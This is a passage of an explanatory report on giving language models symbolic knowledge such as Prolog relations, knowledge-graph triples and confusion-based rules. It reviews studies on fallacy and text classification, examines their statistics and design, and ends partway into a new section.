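# Symbolic knowledge, such as Prolog relations, as an aid to language models: benefits and limits

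## What is symbolic knowledge, and how can a language model be given it?

Symbolic knowledge consists of explicit statements about named things and their relations, in a form that a program can process. "Paris is the capital of France" becomes symbolic knowledge once someone writes it as `capital(paris, france)` and defines what `capital` means. A large language model instead stores what it has learned in the numerical parameters of a neural network. There can be many billions of these parameters, and training adjusts them so that the network predicts the next piece of a text. The network contains no line about Paris that someone could correct, and the model can state a wrong capital in the same tone as the right one.

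Researchers try to give language models symbolic knowledge as written statements, which people can read, check and change without retraining the model. One use is classifying texts when the categories resemble each other. In *Follow My Lead*, Wang, Bansal and colleagues (2025) asked models to name the fallacy in short arguments and noticed that they often mistook contextomy and the accent fallacy for each other. Contextomy distorts a statement by changing its context, while the accent fallacy does so by stressing particular words. The researchers then wrote a file in the programming language Prolog that listed which fallacies are related, and had the models read it.

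### Facts, rules and queries

Prolog is short for "programming in logic". *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (Körner, Leuschel and colleagues, 2022) dates the language's first version to 1972. A programmer states facts and rules, then asks queries, which an interpreter answers by logical search. The program below is an illustration and isn't taken from a study.

```prolog
often_confused(accent, contextomy).

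confusable(X, Y) :- often_confused(X, Y).
confusable(X, Y) :- often_confused(Y, X).
```

The first line is a fact, which the interpreter treats as true without conditions. It states a confusion relation, meaning that people or models often mistake one of the two categories for the other. The other two lines are rules. The sign `:-` means "if", lowercase words name particular things, and capital letters are variables that can stand for anything. Together, the rules make X and Y confusable if the file lists them as often confused in either order.

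A query has the same form as the conditions of a rule. To find out what contextomy is confusable with, the user types `?- confusable(contextomy, Z).` and the interpreter proceeds as follows:

1. It goes through the file from the top, looking for a fact or the left side of a rule that matches the query. The first match is the first `confusable` rule, with X as contextomy and Y as the unknown Z.
2. It replaces the query with the condition of that rule, so the goal is now `often_confused(contextomy, Z)`.
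3. The only fact has accent in first place, where the goal needs contextomy. The goal fails.
4. The interpreter goes back to the last point where it had a choice and tries the second rule. The goal is now `often_confused(Z, contextomy)`.
5. This matches the fact if Z is accent. No goals remain, and the interpreter reports `Z = accent`.

This method is called backward chaining, because the search starts from the question and works back through the rules to the facts. Returning to an earlier choice, as in step 4, is called backtracking. *Proof Search* (Blackburn, Bos and Striegnitz, 2003) traces a slightly longer case, in which the interpreter satisfies two of a rule's three conditions before it finds that its first choice was wrong. According to Körner and colleagues, standard Prolog searches in a fixed order. It tries the clauses (facts and rules) from top to bottom and the conditions within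 a rule from left to right, and follows each path to its end before it tries another.

### Running a program and reading it

Two rules and a second predicate may seem a clumsy way to express that confusion goes both ways. A single line has the same logical content:

```prolog
often_confused(X, Y) :- often_confused(Y, X).
```

Suppose someone puts this line under the fact, in place of the two `confusable` rules, and asks whether the accent fallacy is often confused with equivocation, the fallacy of shifting between two meanings of a word. No fact matches `often_confused(accent, equivocation)`, so the interpreter applies the rule and tries `often_confused(equivocation, accent)`. No fact matches that either, and the rule turns it back into the original goal. The interpreter keeps no record of the goals it is already working on, so it keeps swapping the two names until somebody stops it. A query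 about contextomy does return accent, but each request for another answer returns accent again. If the rule is above the fact, the query never returns even one answer.

This fault is well known. SWI-Prolog's notebook *Non-termination of SLD resolution* demonstrates it on part of the London Underground, where a rule that connections run both ways sends the search in circles. (SLD resolution is Prolog's search procedure.) The notebook's cure starts with a separate predicate that has one rule for each direction, as `confusable` does above. The SWI-Prolog manual describes another cure, called tabling. With one extra line in the program, the interpreter stores goals and their answers in a table, and when it meets the same goal again, it uses the table instead of starting over. The tables take up memory, and by default the interpreter does not update them when the facts change.

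A language model that has the one-line rule in its prompt processes it as text instead of executing it. The obvious reading, for a model as for a person, is that the relation is symmetric. A model can therefore still make sense of a file that hangs the interpreter. Similarly, if the file has `accent` in one place and `accent_fallacy` in another, Prolog treats them as unrelated names and the match fails without warning, whereas a model will probably take them for the same thing.

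The drawback of this tolerance is that the model can fail to apply a rule when its conditions hold, or apply it when they don't. *PrologMCP* (Mensfelt, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the steps of a symbolic solver, which preserve correctness by construction, with those of a language model, which has no mechanism to ensure that each step follows from the one before. Over a long chain, the model's errors can accumulate.

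### What counts as false

With the original program, the query `?- confusable(accent, equivocation).` returns `false`, which means only that the interpreter found no proof. Under Prolog's closed-world assumption, anything the program cannot prove counts as false. Negation works the same way, so a condition such as "X and Y are not confusable" succeeds whenever the search for a proof that they are confusable fails.

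The assumption is reasonable when the list is meant to be complete. A railway timetable is, so if it shows no train at 9:40, a traveller can conclude that there is none. But a list of confusions contains only the pairs that somebody happened to observe and write down. The opposite convention, the open-world assumption, treats a missing statement as undecided.

A model that reads the file doesn't automatically follow either convention. It may treat an unlisted pair as safe or fall back on what it learned in training, so if a task depends on one convention, the prompt has to state it. Mensfelt and colleagues had to do this for a benchmark of small logic puzzles because its labels depended on an unusual rule about when a missing fact counts as false.

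### Triples, graphs, taxonomies and ontologies

Much symbolic knowledge exists in simpler forms than Prolog, such as triples. A triple is a fact in three parts: subject, relation and object. *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (Baek, Aji and Saffari, 2023) gives the example (Lady Susan, written by, Jane Austen). The fact in the program above would become (accent, often confused with, contextomy). A collection of triples is called a knowledge graph because it can be drawn as points joined by labelled links. Wikidata is a large public knowledge graph. A plain triple can state a fact but not an if-then rule with variables, so the two `confusable` rules would need additional notation.

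A taxonomy is a tree of categories in which each narrower category belongs to a broader one. The 232 fallacies that Wang and colleagues used are arranged in such a tree, which divides first into formal and informal fallacies. The formal ones then split into four groups, including fallacies of syllogism and of probability, and the informal ones into five, including ambiguity and irrelevance. A taxonomy shows which categories belong together, but these are not necessarily the ones a model mixes up.

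An ontology describes the kinds of things in a field, the relations they can have and the constraints on them. An ontology of publishing might require that the author of a book be a person or an organisation. A knowledge graph alone would accept the triple (Jane Austen, written by, Lady Susan), which has the right parts in the wrong order, but a program could use the ontology to reject it.

### Reading, selecting and running

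A language model can be given symbolic knowledge in three main ways. They differ in which steps are exact, meaning that the same input always gives the same logically determined result, and which are statistical, meaning that the result depends on the probabilities a trained network assigns.

The simplest way to give a model symbolic knowledge is to put it in the prompt, the text that the model receives along with its task. The fallacy models received their Prolog file this way. The file is exact, in that its author controls and can check every line. But the model processes it statistically, so it may miss the relevant line, interpret it differently from how the author meant it, or fail to use it in the answer. Writing the file in Prolog does not change this, because no Prolog interpreter runs it.

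A program can also use symbolic knowledge before the model answers, to select which facts or candidate categories the model sees. With a taxonomy, a model might first decide that a text contains an informal fallacy of ambiguity, and a program would then show it only the fallacies in that group. The lookup is exact, because the same group always yields the same candidates. The final choice among the candidates is usually statistical, and so is the decision that triggers the lookup, which means an early mistake can exclude the right answer. To allow for such mistakes, Wang and colleagues let the models revise earlier decisions at each level in their own test of the hierarchy.

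In the remaining arrangement, an interpreter runs the knowledge and returns a result. Often the model must first translate the problem into logic, a step called formalization. In the system of Mensfelt and colleagues, the model writes a Prolog program and a query, and a server runs them. If Prolog reports an error, the model receives the message and tries again, with up to five attempts in total. The interpreter's inference is exact, but it depends on the model's statistical translation. Prolog reports an error for a missing bracket, but not for a well-formed rule that means something other than the original sentence, in which case it solves a different problem from the one posed.

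People can do part of the translation. *Socrates or Smartypants* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) generated fallacious sentences as test material. The researchers wrote the Prolog rules for each type of fallacy and had a model supply additional facts. Prolog then found the combinations of facts that satisfied a rule, and a model turned these into fluent English. The quality of the additional facts still depended on the model that wrote them.

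### From expert systems to prompts

Researchers gave computers explicit knowledge long before language models existed. Expert systems, popular in the 1980s, combined hand-written facts and rules with an inference engine that applied them. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2025) attributes the decline of rule-based AI to the labour of defining rules for every task, poor handling of messy real-world data and slow computation. Neural networks took over, and combining them with symbolic knowledge or inference is now called neurosymbolic AI. In 2023 Baek and colleagues published KAPING, a method that places facts from a knowledge graph in the prompt of an unmodified language model. Other researchers had models write logic for a solver to run, at first building a separate connection for each project. By 2026 Mensfelt and colleagues were offering Prolog as a standard tool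 that many different AI agents can call.

KAPING finds the things that a question mentions, looks up their triples in the graph, and uses a separate neural network to rank the triples by how close they are in meaning to the question. It then puts the ten closest into the prompt as plain text, above the question. The ranking is needed because graphs are large. In one of the test sets, 27% of the questions concerned things with more than 1,000 triples.

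Baek and colleagues tested the method on eleven models. On 1,466 questions linked to Wikidata, average accuracy rose from 32.9% without any triples to 50.7% with KAPING. The largest model, the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, gained much less, rising from 67.6% to 69.6%. With randomly chosen triples about the same things, average accuracy still rose, to 38.3%, but GPT-3's fell to 60.6%, so irrelevant facts lowered the strongest model's accuracy by more than relevant ones raised it. All these models are far weaker than current ones, and the results are little guide to how much a 2026 model would gain.

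In one example, GPT-3's unaided answer was that the musician Alex Chilton died in a car accident in 1979. With the correct triples in the prompt, it gave New Orleans and 2010. With false triples, it gave Los Angeles and 2000. The researchers took this as a sign that a model can adapt to updated facts, but it equally shows the model repeating an error in the supplied knowledge.

The run with random triples resembles an ablation, an experiment that removes or adds one part of a method, here the ranking by relevance, to measure what that part contributes. KAPING's accuracy score counts an answer as right if it contains the name of the correct thing, which suits factual questions. Studies of classification often report macro F1 instead. This is the plain average of the F1 scores for each category, where F1 = 2PR/(P + R), P is the share of the model's assignments to that category that are correct,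 and R is the share of the category's true cases that the model finds. The choice of score matters when some categories are rare. In Xu and colleagues' collection of 502 fallacious Reddit posts, three of the fourteen types of fallacy make up 79.7% of the data. A model that never recognised the other eleven could still reach fairly high accuracy, but its macro F1 could not exceed 3/14, or about 0.21.

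## Did a Prolog file of related fallacies make models better at naming fallacies?

All three models that Wang and colleagues compared named the most fallacies correctly when they had the Prolog file. But the models also had a different prompt in that condition, and the researchers had compiled the file from errors on the same statements they used for the test. The experiment shows that the whole procedure raised accuracy, clearly for one model, but not how much the file contributed.

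### The test statements

The statements came from FALLACIES, a dataset that Hong, Zhang and colleagues built to measure how well models find errors in reasoning (*A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models*, 2023). They took 232 types of fallacy from reference works, 24 of them formal and 208 informal. GPT-4 drafted fallacious arguments for each type from its definition, and human experts corrected the drafts. The experts then changed each argument as little as possible to make its conclusion follow.

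One fallacious argument runs: if you have a pinna (the outer ear), you can hear; you have no pinna; therefore you cannot hear. This is denying the antecedent, since the first premise doesn't rule out hearing without a pinna. The corrected version changes the first premise to "if you have no pinna, you cannot hear." This premise is false, but the dataset tests only whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and now it does.

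Each type has ten fallacious and ten correct arguments, for a total of 4,640. Three other experts relabelled a random 50 of them. Their agreement with the original labels averaged 0.856 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

In 2023, GPT-4 could tell fallacious from correct arguments with 87.7% accuracy, but it scored only 35.0% when it had to pick the type of fallacy from the list of 232 names. Most other models scored below 10% at this. The 35.0% average gives the few formal fallacies, as a group, as much weight as the many informal ones. If every type counted equally, GPT-4 would score about 31%.

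Hong and colleagues also tried putting the definition of the relevant fallacy in the prompt before asking whether an argument was correct. GPT-4's accuracy rose by 0.3 points, but most other models became less accurate. Wang and colleagues cite this result as a reason to give models something more detailed than definitions.

For their own test, they used the first fallacious argument of each type in the dataset and none of the correct arguments, so the models never had to decide whether an argument was fallacious.

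### Four ways of asking

In the simplest condition, the models received a description and the logical form of every fallacy and chose one fallacy. In the hierarchical condition, they first chose between formal and informal fallacies, then chose a group, then a single fallacy. An answer counted as correct only if all three choices were right.

For the other two conditions, the researchers had language models break each description into yes/no questions, which they then checked and revised in three rounds. The questions for the accent fallacy are, in slightly different words:

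1. Does someone make an original claim?
2. Does the original claim put stress on something?
3. Does someone reinterpret the claim by stressing a different word or phrase?
4. Does the change of stress alter the meaning?

A fallacy matches only if the answers to all four questions are yes. In the steps condition, the models had these questions for all 232 fallacies. The researchers told them to work through the fallacies silently, stop at the first exact match, and reply with the name of that fallacy followed by the reasons.

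In the last condition, the models had the same questions and the Prolog file, which they read as text. The prompt set out a procedure in three steps:

1. Read the file of yes/no questions. For every fallacy in it, answer the questions and compare the answers with the expected ones.
2. Read the Prolog file and find all the fallacies that are often confused with the result of step 1. Go back to the yes/no questions and work through them for each of these fallacies.
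3. Compare all the results and select the fallacy that fits best, considering the strength of the match, the quality of the analysis and its logical consistency. Give complete reasoning for the choice.

The table gives the share of the 232 statements that each model named correctly.

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions only | 42.2% | 44.0% | 43.5% |
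| Three-tier hierarchy | 25.9% | 25.9% | 24.6% |
| Yes/no steps | 55.2% | 36.6% | 39.2% |
| Yes/no steps and Prolog relations | 62.9% | 47.8% | 52.2% |

With the Prolog file, Claude gave 48 more correct answers than with descriptions alone, Gemini 20 more and GPT-4o 9 more. (The paper's introduction reports a gain of 3.4 points for GPT-4o, but the results table implies 3.8.) Claude made most of its gain when it was given the steps, before it had the Prolog file. GPT-4o and Gemini did worse with the steps than with descriptions, and exceeded their original scores only when they had the Prolog file.

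### The researchers' explanation

Wang and colleagues say the relations helped because they made the model compare its first answer with a few similar fallacies, instead of choosing only once from 232.

They think a second look is needed because later steps almost never corrected a first classification that was far from the right one. In the hierarchy, most errors occurred in the choice of group. The models could revise that choice, but they usually picked a fallacy consistent with it. Claude's wrong answers tended towards hasty generalization and the complex question fallacy, GPT-4o's towards abusive ad hominem and the undistributed middle, and Gemini's towards appeal to emotion and alleged certainty.

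The remaining errors give this explanation some support. In the last condition, the right fallacy was the second choice in 39% of Claude's wrong answers, 20% of GPT-4o's and 19% of Gemini's. If second choices had counted, Claude would have scored about 77%. A better comparison of the leading candidates could therefore have corrected some of these errors.

Some of the remaining errors may come from overlap between the types in FALLACIES rather than from faulty reasoning. For instance, appeal to emotion includes appeal to anger and appeal to fear. A model that labels an appeal to anger as an appeal to emotion gets no credit, though its answer is defensible. A file of confusions would also record this pair, even though the model has not really confused two different things.

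### Relations taken from the test itself

The researchers built the Prolog file from the mistakes models made when given only descriptions. They then tested the file on the same 232 statements.

Suppose a model, given only descriptions, labels the contextomy statement as an accent fallacy. The researchers then add that pair of fallacies to the file. In the last condition, the model reads the same statement again, probably makes the same first guess, and finds contextomy among the fallacies to check next. The file has led it to the right answer from a mistake the researchers already knew about. Given a new case of contextomy, the model might first guess a different fallacy that the file doesn't connect to contextomy.

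With descriptions only, each model got at least 130 statements wrong, so there were many such mistakes to use. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the file is based on a limited sample, but they present this as a problem of coverage, meaning that the file will miss some real confusions. The limited sample also means that the measured gain probably overstates how much the file would help with new statements. A cleaner test was possible, because FALLACIES has nine more fallacious arguments of each type, or 2,088 in all.

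### The first-match problem

The steps condition is a poor baseline for judging the relations because its rule of stopping at the first match itself causes errors. A model that follows the rule gives the right answer only if every earlier fallacy in the list fails its checks.

Assume that a wrong fallacy passes all its checks by mistake 1% of the time, independently of the others. For a fallacy halfway down the list, with 115 others before it, the chance of getting there without a false match is 0.99^115, or about 31%. For the last fallacy in the list it is about 10%. If *q* is the rate of false matches, the average over all 232 positions is

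(1 − (1 − *q*)^232) / (232*q*).

At a rate of 1%, this comes to 39%, even if the right fallacy always passes its own checks. At 0.5%, it is 59%. A small difference in how carefully a model answers the questions can therefore make a large difference to its accuracy, which might help explain why Claude did better with the steps while the other two models did worse. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that Claude follows instructions better and is less biased towards particular fallacies.

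The 1% is only an assumption, and false matches are unlikely to be independent. If the file lists appeal to emotion before appeal to anger, the broader fallacy will match nearly every appeal to anger, and a model that follows the rule will rarely reach the narrower one.

In the last condition, the models were told to collect the matches and choose the best one, which removes the problem. This instruction could have raised accuracy even if the Prolog file had been empty.

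### Other differences between the conditions

The prompt for the steps required the model to name the fallacy before writing any reasoning, whereas the prompt for the last condition asked for complete reasoning. This difference could also have raised accuracy in the last condition, since models often do better when they can write out intermediate steps before answering. The researchers also tested o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it writes its reply, in both conditions, and the results are some evidence that this difference was not the main cause. If naming the fallacy first were the main obstacle, o4-mini should have done clearly better than GPT-4o with the steps, but the two models' results were almost identical.

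With both files in the prompt, Claude often needed several turns before it followed the whole procedure. Those turns may have given it extra chances to reconsider, and the researchers did not measure any effect of this separately.

In step 1, the model is supposed to check every fallacy in the file. If it does, it has already checked all the related fallacies before step 2, and the Prolog relations can only make it repeat work. The relations can supply new candidates only if the model skipped some checks in step 1.

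The models probably skipped some of the checks they were told to make. Wang and colleagues report that the models followed the instructions inconsistently, and that Claude described its first classifications as often based on intuitive pattern recognition. A model's description of its own processing is weak evidence, but a small trial also supports this explanation. When the researchers split the task into individual queries, accuracy on 27 statements rose from 54.7% to 66.7%, or about three more correct answers. The work took two days because of limits on how fast they could send queries. The Prolog file may therefore have been an easy substitute for checks that the models were supposed to make anyway. That would be useful in practice, but it would not show that the models drew any logical inference from the relations.

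The study lacks the comparisons needed to isolate the file's contribution, so it provides no evidence that Prolog is better than a plain list. One comparison could keep the last prompt but choose the pairs at random, so that the model would still take a second look, but at unrelated fallacies. Baek and colleagues used random triples in a similar way to test whether relevance mattered. Another could keep the last prompt but write the same pairs in ordinary English, so that any difference would come from the notation. A third could give the model the descriptions and relations without the yes/no questions, to show whether the file helps by itself.

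### How much could be chance?

With only 232 statements, a few lucky or unlucky answers can shift the result noticeably. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the accuracies in two conditions and *n* is the number of statements in each, the standard error of the difference between two independent samples is

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*).

For accuracies near 45% and *n* = 232, the standard error of the difference is about 4.6 percentage points. As a rule of thumb, a difference has to be about twice that, or roughly 9 points, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

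| Model | Last condition compared with descriptions | Last condition compared with steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +20.7 points (4.6 standard errors) | +7.7 points (1.7) |
| GPT-4o | +3.8 points (0.8) | +11.2 points (2.5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +8.7 points (1.9) | +13.0 points (2.8) |

GPT-4o's gain over descriptions could easily be chance, Gemini's is borderline, and Claude's is far too large to be chance. The order is reversed against the steps condition, where Claude's gain is the least certain. GPT-4o's and Gemini's gains are clearer there, but the steps had made both models worse.

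Both conditions used the same statements, but this calculation treats them as two separate sets, so a paired comparison would be more sensitive. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the statements that a model got right in one condition and wrong in the other.

GPT-4o's net gain over descriptions was nine statements. If it gained 12 and lost 3, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. If it gained 40 and lost 31, the chance would be about 33%. Both cases give the same published accuracies, so telling them apart requires the result for each statement. Even if a paired test were decisive, there would still be the problem that the relations came from the test statements.

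### Better-controlled results with other fallacy data

The makers of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash have since replaced them with stronger models. As of December 2026, neither a replication of the experiment nor a follow-up by the same group seems to have appeared. The best available comparison is a study of a different kind of written help.

Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino (2026), in *Beyond Logical Forms*, used LOGIC, a dataset of short fallacious texts from educational websites, sorted into 13 classes. They had language models read the training examples and extract patterns typical of each fallacy, such as asserting that something is true because nobody has disproved it. They selected patterns on a validation set and put them in the prompt for 299 new test examples.

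They also tried guidelines based on errors. For each fallacy, they showed a model the validation examples it had misclassified and asked it to write advice on detecting that fallacy. The table gives accuracy on the test set.

| Model | Names of fallacies only | With patterns | With guidelines from errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 61.7% | 72.2% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 62.7% | 73.2% | 62.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.7% | 70.5% | 63.5% |
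| GPT-4.1 mini | 57.8% | 63.5% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.8% | 64.5% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 60.5% | 68.5% | 58.8% |

The patterns raised accuracy for all six models, and every gain was statistically significant by McNemar's test. The guidelines raised accuracy for three models and lowered it for three, with an average gain of only 0.4 points. Each guideline described a single fallacy, not a confusion relation, so the result doesn't refute Wang and colleagues' approach. It does show that guidance derived from a model's mistakes can lose most of its value on new examples.

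The benefit of the patterns also varied with the material. On televised US election debates, o4-mini scored 67.3% with no patterns and 65.5% with the patterns from LOGIC. With patterns extracted from the debates themselves, it reached 74.1%.

Papadopulos and colleagues found, as the earlier study had, that when the model's first choice was wrong, the right answer was often among its next few. When o4-mini had to return the five most similar patterns, its first choice was right 66.7% of the time, but one of its first two was right 75.1% of the time and one of the five 88.5%. Asking for five patterns made the first choice less accurate, however. When the model had to find only one matching pattern, it was right 70.1% of the time.

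### When the labels are in doubt

A model can score low even when it has understood an argument. In *ForEx*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 15 model configurations, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 107 statements about climate change. Only about 20% of the models' labels matched the human ones.

That figure makes the models look worse than they were. They could give up to three labels per statement, but most statements had only one human label, so many of the models' labels were bound to count as mismatches. Converted into counts, the percentages give about 54 matching labels for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 53 for GPT-5 and 54 for the much older GPT-4o, so the comparison with human labels showed no advantage for the newer models.

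Some of those labels are hard to defend from the text alone. In one statement, US emissions of several pollutants are reported to have fallen by almost 70% between 1970 and 2014. The human label was ad hominem, an attack on a person, while the label from all 15 configurations was faulty generalization. Another statement, which gives only the current workplace of a man named Barrie, had the human label intentional fallacy. The annotators may have seen the surrounding article, which the models did not have. A list of the models' apparent confusions would therefore partly reflect missing context and doubtful labels.

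### Naming a fallacy and detecting one

A model that names fallacies well may still label sound arguments as fallacious. Xu and colleagues tested nine models and found that those that reason at length before answering were generally better at naming the type of fallacy, but often worse at deciding whether there was one, because they overanalysed correct sentences and wrongly flagged them as fallacious.

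Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, offer an explanation. Many fallacies share an argumentation scheme, or pattern of reasoning, with legitimate arguments. For example, citing a climatologist and citing a talk-show host on the climate are both appeals to authority, but only the second is a fallacy. Most test collections contain very few legitimate arguments that resemble fallacies in this way. Annotators found three such arguments among 183 non-fallacious items from four collections.

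The researchers therefore generated correct arguments that used the same schemes as known fallacies. A classifier trained on one of the collections wrongly flagged 58.9% of these arguments, compared with 16.6% of the collection's own non-fallacious items. When the correct arguments used a different scheme from the original fallacy, the classifier assigned the label associated with the new scheme 85.9% of the time. It had learned to recognise the pattern of reasoning but not to judge whether the argument used it properly. Three language models with no training on these collections showed the same tendency.

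Singh and colleagues also found that, of the fallacies the classifier got wrong in the original test, it labelled 76.9% as not being fallacies and assigned the rest to the wrong type. A file of confusable fallacies could help only with the wrong types. The proportions would differ with 232 overlapping types instead of eight, but for most practical uses a model has to decide both whether there is a fallacy and which type it is. The experiment with the Prolog file covers only the choice of type.

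### Resisting a fallacious argument

Another ability is to keep a correct answer when someone argues against it with fallacies. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured this with LoFa, a benchmark of 1,952 factual questions and almost 19,500 misleading arguments covering ten types of fallacy. They first checked that a model knew the answer and kept it when given a bare false claim. They then presented up to three fallacious arguments for that claim and asked the question again after each one. The score is the share of these initially firm answers that had not become wrong after the third argument.

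Average scores ranged from 59.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, to 89.5% for DeepSeek-V3. Scores also varied by fallacy. Llama 3.1 405B resisted circular reasoning 93.0% of the time but equivocation only 29.4%. On one set of questions, GPT-4 resisted appeals to authority only 39.2% of the time. Asking it to reason step by step improved its resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 points, but its score for appeals to authority fell by 1.9 points.

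All of these models are old now. The arguments also combined fallacious reasoning with invented facts, and Shen and colleagues did not test the invented facts without the fallacies, so some of the models may have been persuaded more by the false evidence than by the bad logic.

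## Is it enough to say which categories are confused, or must the model be told how they differ?

The Prolog file specified which fallacies the models should compare, but not how those fallacies differ. The models had to work that out themselves, as the reader of a confusion relation always must. In an online shop's catalogue, for example, the relation might link *Plants* and *Gardening Tools*. A distinguishing rule would add that seeds belong in *Plants* and grow bags in *Gardening Tools*.

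Gupta, Giri and Talur (2026) measured the effect of each kind of knowledge separately in *From Confusion to Clarity*. They collected a model's confusions on training texts and tested on other texts, which avoids the main weakness of the fallacy experiment. Their results suggest that a record of confusions helps mainly when the right category would otherwise be missing from the model's options, and that a rule is more useful when the category is already there.

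### From counted errors to written rules

The researchers used three collections of texts:

- Flipkart, product listings from an Indian online shop, with 351 categories on three levels;
- Web of Science, academic papers, with 134 categories on two levels;
- LEDGAR, provisions from contracts, with 100 categories on one level.

In the main experiment, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B both wrote the rules and classified the texts. A separate network first retrieved the ten categories closest in meaning to each text, and Qwen chose among them.

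The preparation takes place once for each collection:

1. Run the classifier on the training texts and count its errors by direction. The count *c*(A→B) is the number of texts from category A that the model put in B.
2. Rank the directed pairs by this count, and keep the smallest set that covers at least 75% of all errors. On Flipkart, 3,564 errors produced 488 such pairs.
3. Find each category's partner. For A, this is the category B with the highest total of *c*(A→B) + *c*(B→A).
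4. For every error in the selected pairs, show a language model the text, the right category and the wrong one. Ask what marks the text as belonging to the right category, why the wrong one was tempting, and which clue would help with other texts.
5. For each directed pair, have the model look for clues that recur in these notes and write one rule from them.
6. If the errors ran in both directions, merge the two rules. Flipkart ended up with 455 rules.

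For a new text, the program retrieves ten categories and adds the partner of each, which gives an average of 18 candidates on Flipkart. It then inserts every rule whose two categories are both on the list, and the model chooses a category in a single call.

One rule concerns tablet cases, which Flipkart sells under both *Computers* and *Mobiles & Accessories*. The rule assigns a listing to *Mobiles & Accessories* if the text names a particular brand and model of tablet, and to *Computers* if it stresses general materials or compatibility with several devices. A language model could hardly infer this from the category names.

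The partners, by contrast, are added to the list without comment. The program, not the model, uses the confusion relation, whereas the fallacy models had to read it.

### The effect of partners and of rules

The table gives macro F1 at the finest level of each collection.

| Condition | Flipkart | Web of Science | LEDGAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories in the prompt | 65.5 | 56.6 | 57.1 |
| Ten retrieved categories | 66.7 | 53.4 | 54.3 |
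| Retrieved categories and partners | 74.2 | 53.6 | 58.3 |
| Retrieved categories and rules | 68.8 | 57.8 | 55.9 |
| Retrieved categories, partners and rules | 76.7 | 57.7 | 58.9 |

On Flipkart, adding only the partners raised the score with retrieval by 7.5 points, and adding only the rules raised it by 2.1. On Web of Science, the partners added almost nothing, while the rules added 4.4 points. On LEDGAR, the partners helped more than the rules, as on Flipkart, but the gains were smaller.

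To get a text right, the model needs the right category among its candidates and then has to choose it. If recall is the share of texts whose right category is on the list, and *m* is the share of those texts for which the model chooses wrongly, then

accuracy = recall × (1 − *m*).

For Flipkart, the published figures give the following results.

| Condition | Recall | Wrong choices (*m*) | Implied accuracy |
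|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 86% | 15.5% | 72.7% |
| With partners | 98.1% | 21.9% | 76.6% |
| With rules | 86% | 13.1% | 74.7% |
| With both | 98.1% | 17.1% | 81.3% |

Adding the partners put the right category on the list for another 12% of the texts, but accuracy rose by only about 4 points. The model had more similar options to choose from, and the texts that retrieval had failed on were probably harder. Adding the rules raised accuracy by almost 5 more points.

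On Web of Science, the main difficulty was choosing among the candidates. With retrieval alone, the model chose wrongly for 31.9% of the texts whose correct category was on the list. Adding partners raised this error rate to 38.8%, which cancelled out their benefit to recall. Using rules without partners lowered it to 26.5%.

The gain on Web of Science is less impressive than it looks because retrieval had first lowered the score. The full method beat a prompt listing all 134 categories by 1.1 points in the main run and by 0.3 points in a repeat, which could easily be chance. On Flipkart, the strongest alternative, retrieving 20 categories instead of ten, scored 72.3. The full method beat it by 4.4 points in the main run and by a statistically significant 2.7 points in the repeat.

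Past errors were a better guide than similarity of meaning to which categories belonged on the list. Partners achieved a recall of 98.1% with 18 categories, while retrieval achieved 92.4% with 20 and needed about 50 to match the partners' recall.

The Prolog relations may have helped with fallacies in a similar way, by drawing attention to types that the model had skipped.

### Rules for pairs or descriptions of categories?

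A rule about two categories can be rewritten as a separate description of each, which Gupta and colleagues tried on Flipkart. For *Girls Wear* and *Infants Wear*, the paired version gives the words in a listing that point to one category rather than the other. The separate version lists the typical features of girls' clothes and infants' clothes under separate headings, without comparing them.

When the list included partners, macro F1 was 74.2 without any such knowledge, 74.8 with descriptions and 76.7 with paired rules. The share of wrong choices fell from 21.9% to 18.5% with descriptions and to 17.1% with paired rules. Descriptions reduced errors by more than two thirds as much as paired rules did, but hardly changed macro F1, which gives rare categories as much weight as common ones.

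When the researchers repeated their main experiment, some scores shifted by as much as 1.8 points, nearly as much as the 1.9-point advantage of paired rules. They also compared the two formats with only one model on one collection, so the advantage is plausible but far from certain.

An older result shows why comparing two categories might help. Lu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Boundary Ambiguity and Inherent Bias for Text Classification*, found that GPT-3.5 Turbo chose correctly 94.3% of the time between two categories, but only 32.5% of the time among 60. Accuracy also fell as the options became more alike. Their method shortened the list, then had the model compare two candidates at a time, inferring their similarities and differences from labelled examples.

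This procedure raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average accuracy on four collections from 40.2% to 62.0%. Much of the gain came from other parts of the procedure, since the model reached 56.1% with examples but no written comparison. For Llama 2 70B, writing out the comparison lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.2%. At least for these old models, an instruction to find the difference could not reliably replace an explanation of it.

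*MedRAG* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used triples to tell a model how similar diseases differ. The data were records of patients with chronic pain, who had 33 different diagnoses among them. A language model generated features that help to tell similar diseases apart, such as (lumbar spondylosis, has symptom, stiffness or pain in the lower back). For each patient, a program found the group of diseases that best matched the symptoms and gave that group's triples to the model making the diagnosis.

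All seven models became better at naming the exact diagnosis. GPT-4o improved from 60.4% to 73.2%. But at the broadest level of diagnosis, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 83.0% to 70.6% and GPT-4o mini from 88.7% to 85.9%. Details that distinguish similar diagnoses may distract a model that first has to find the right broad category. The test was small. Many of the percentages fit a set of 53 patients, in which case GPT-4o's gain amounts to about seven people. Selecting a group also narrowed the choice, so the gains can't all be attributed to the triples.

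### Naming the likely confusion in the prompt

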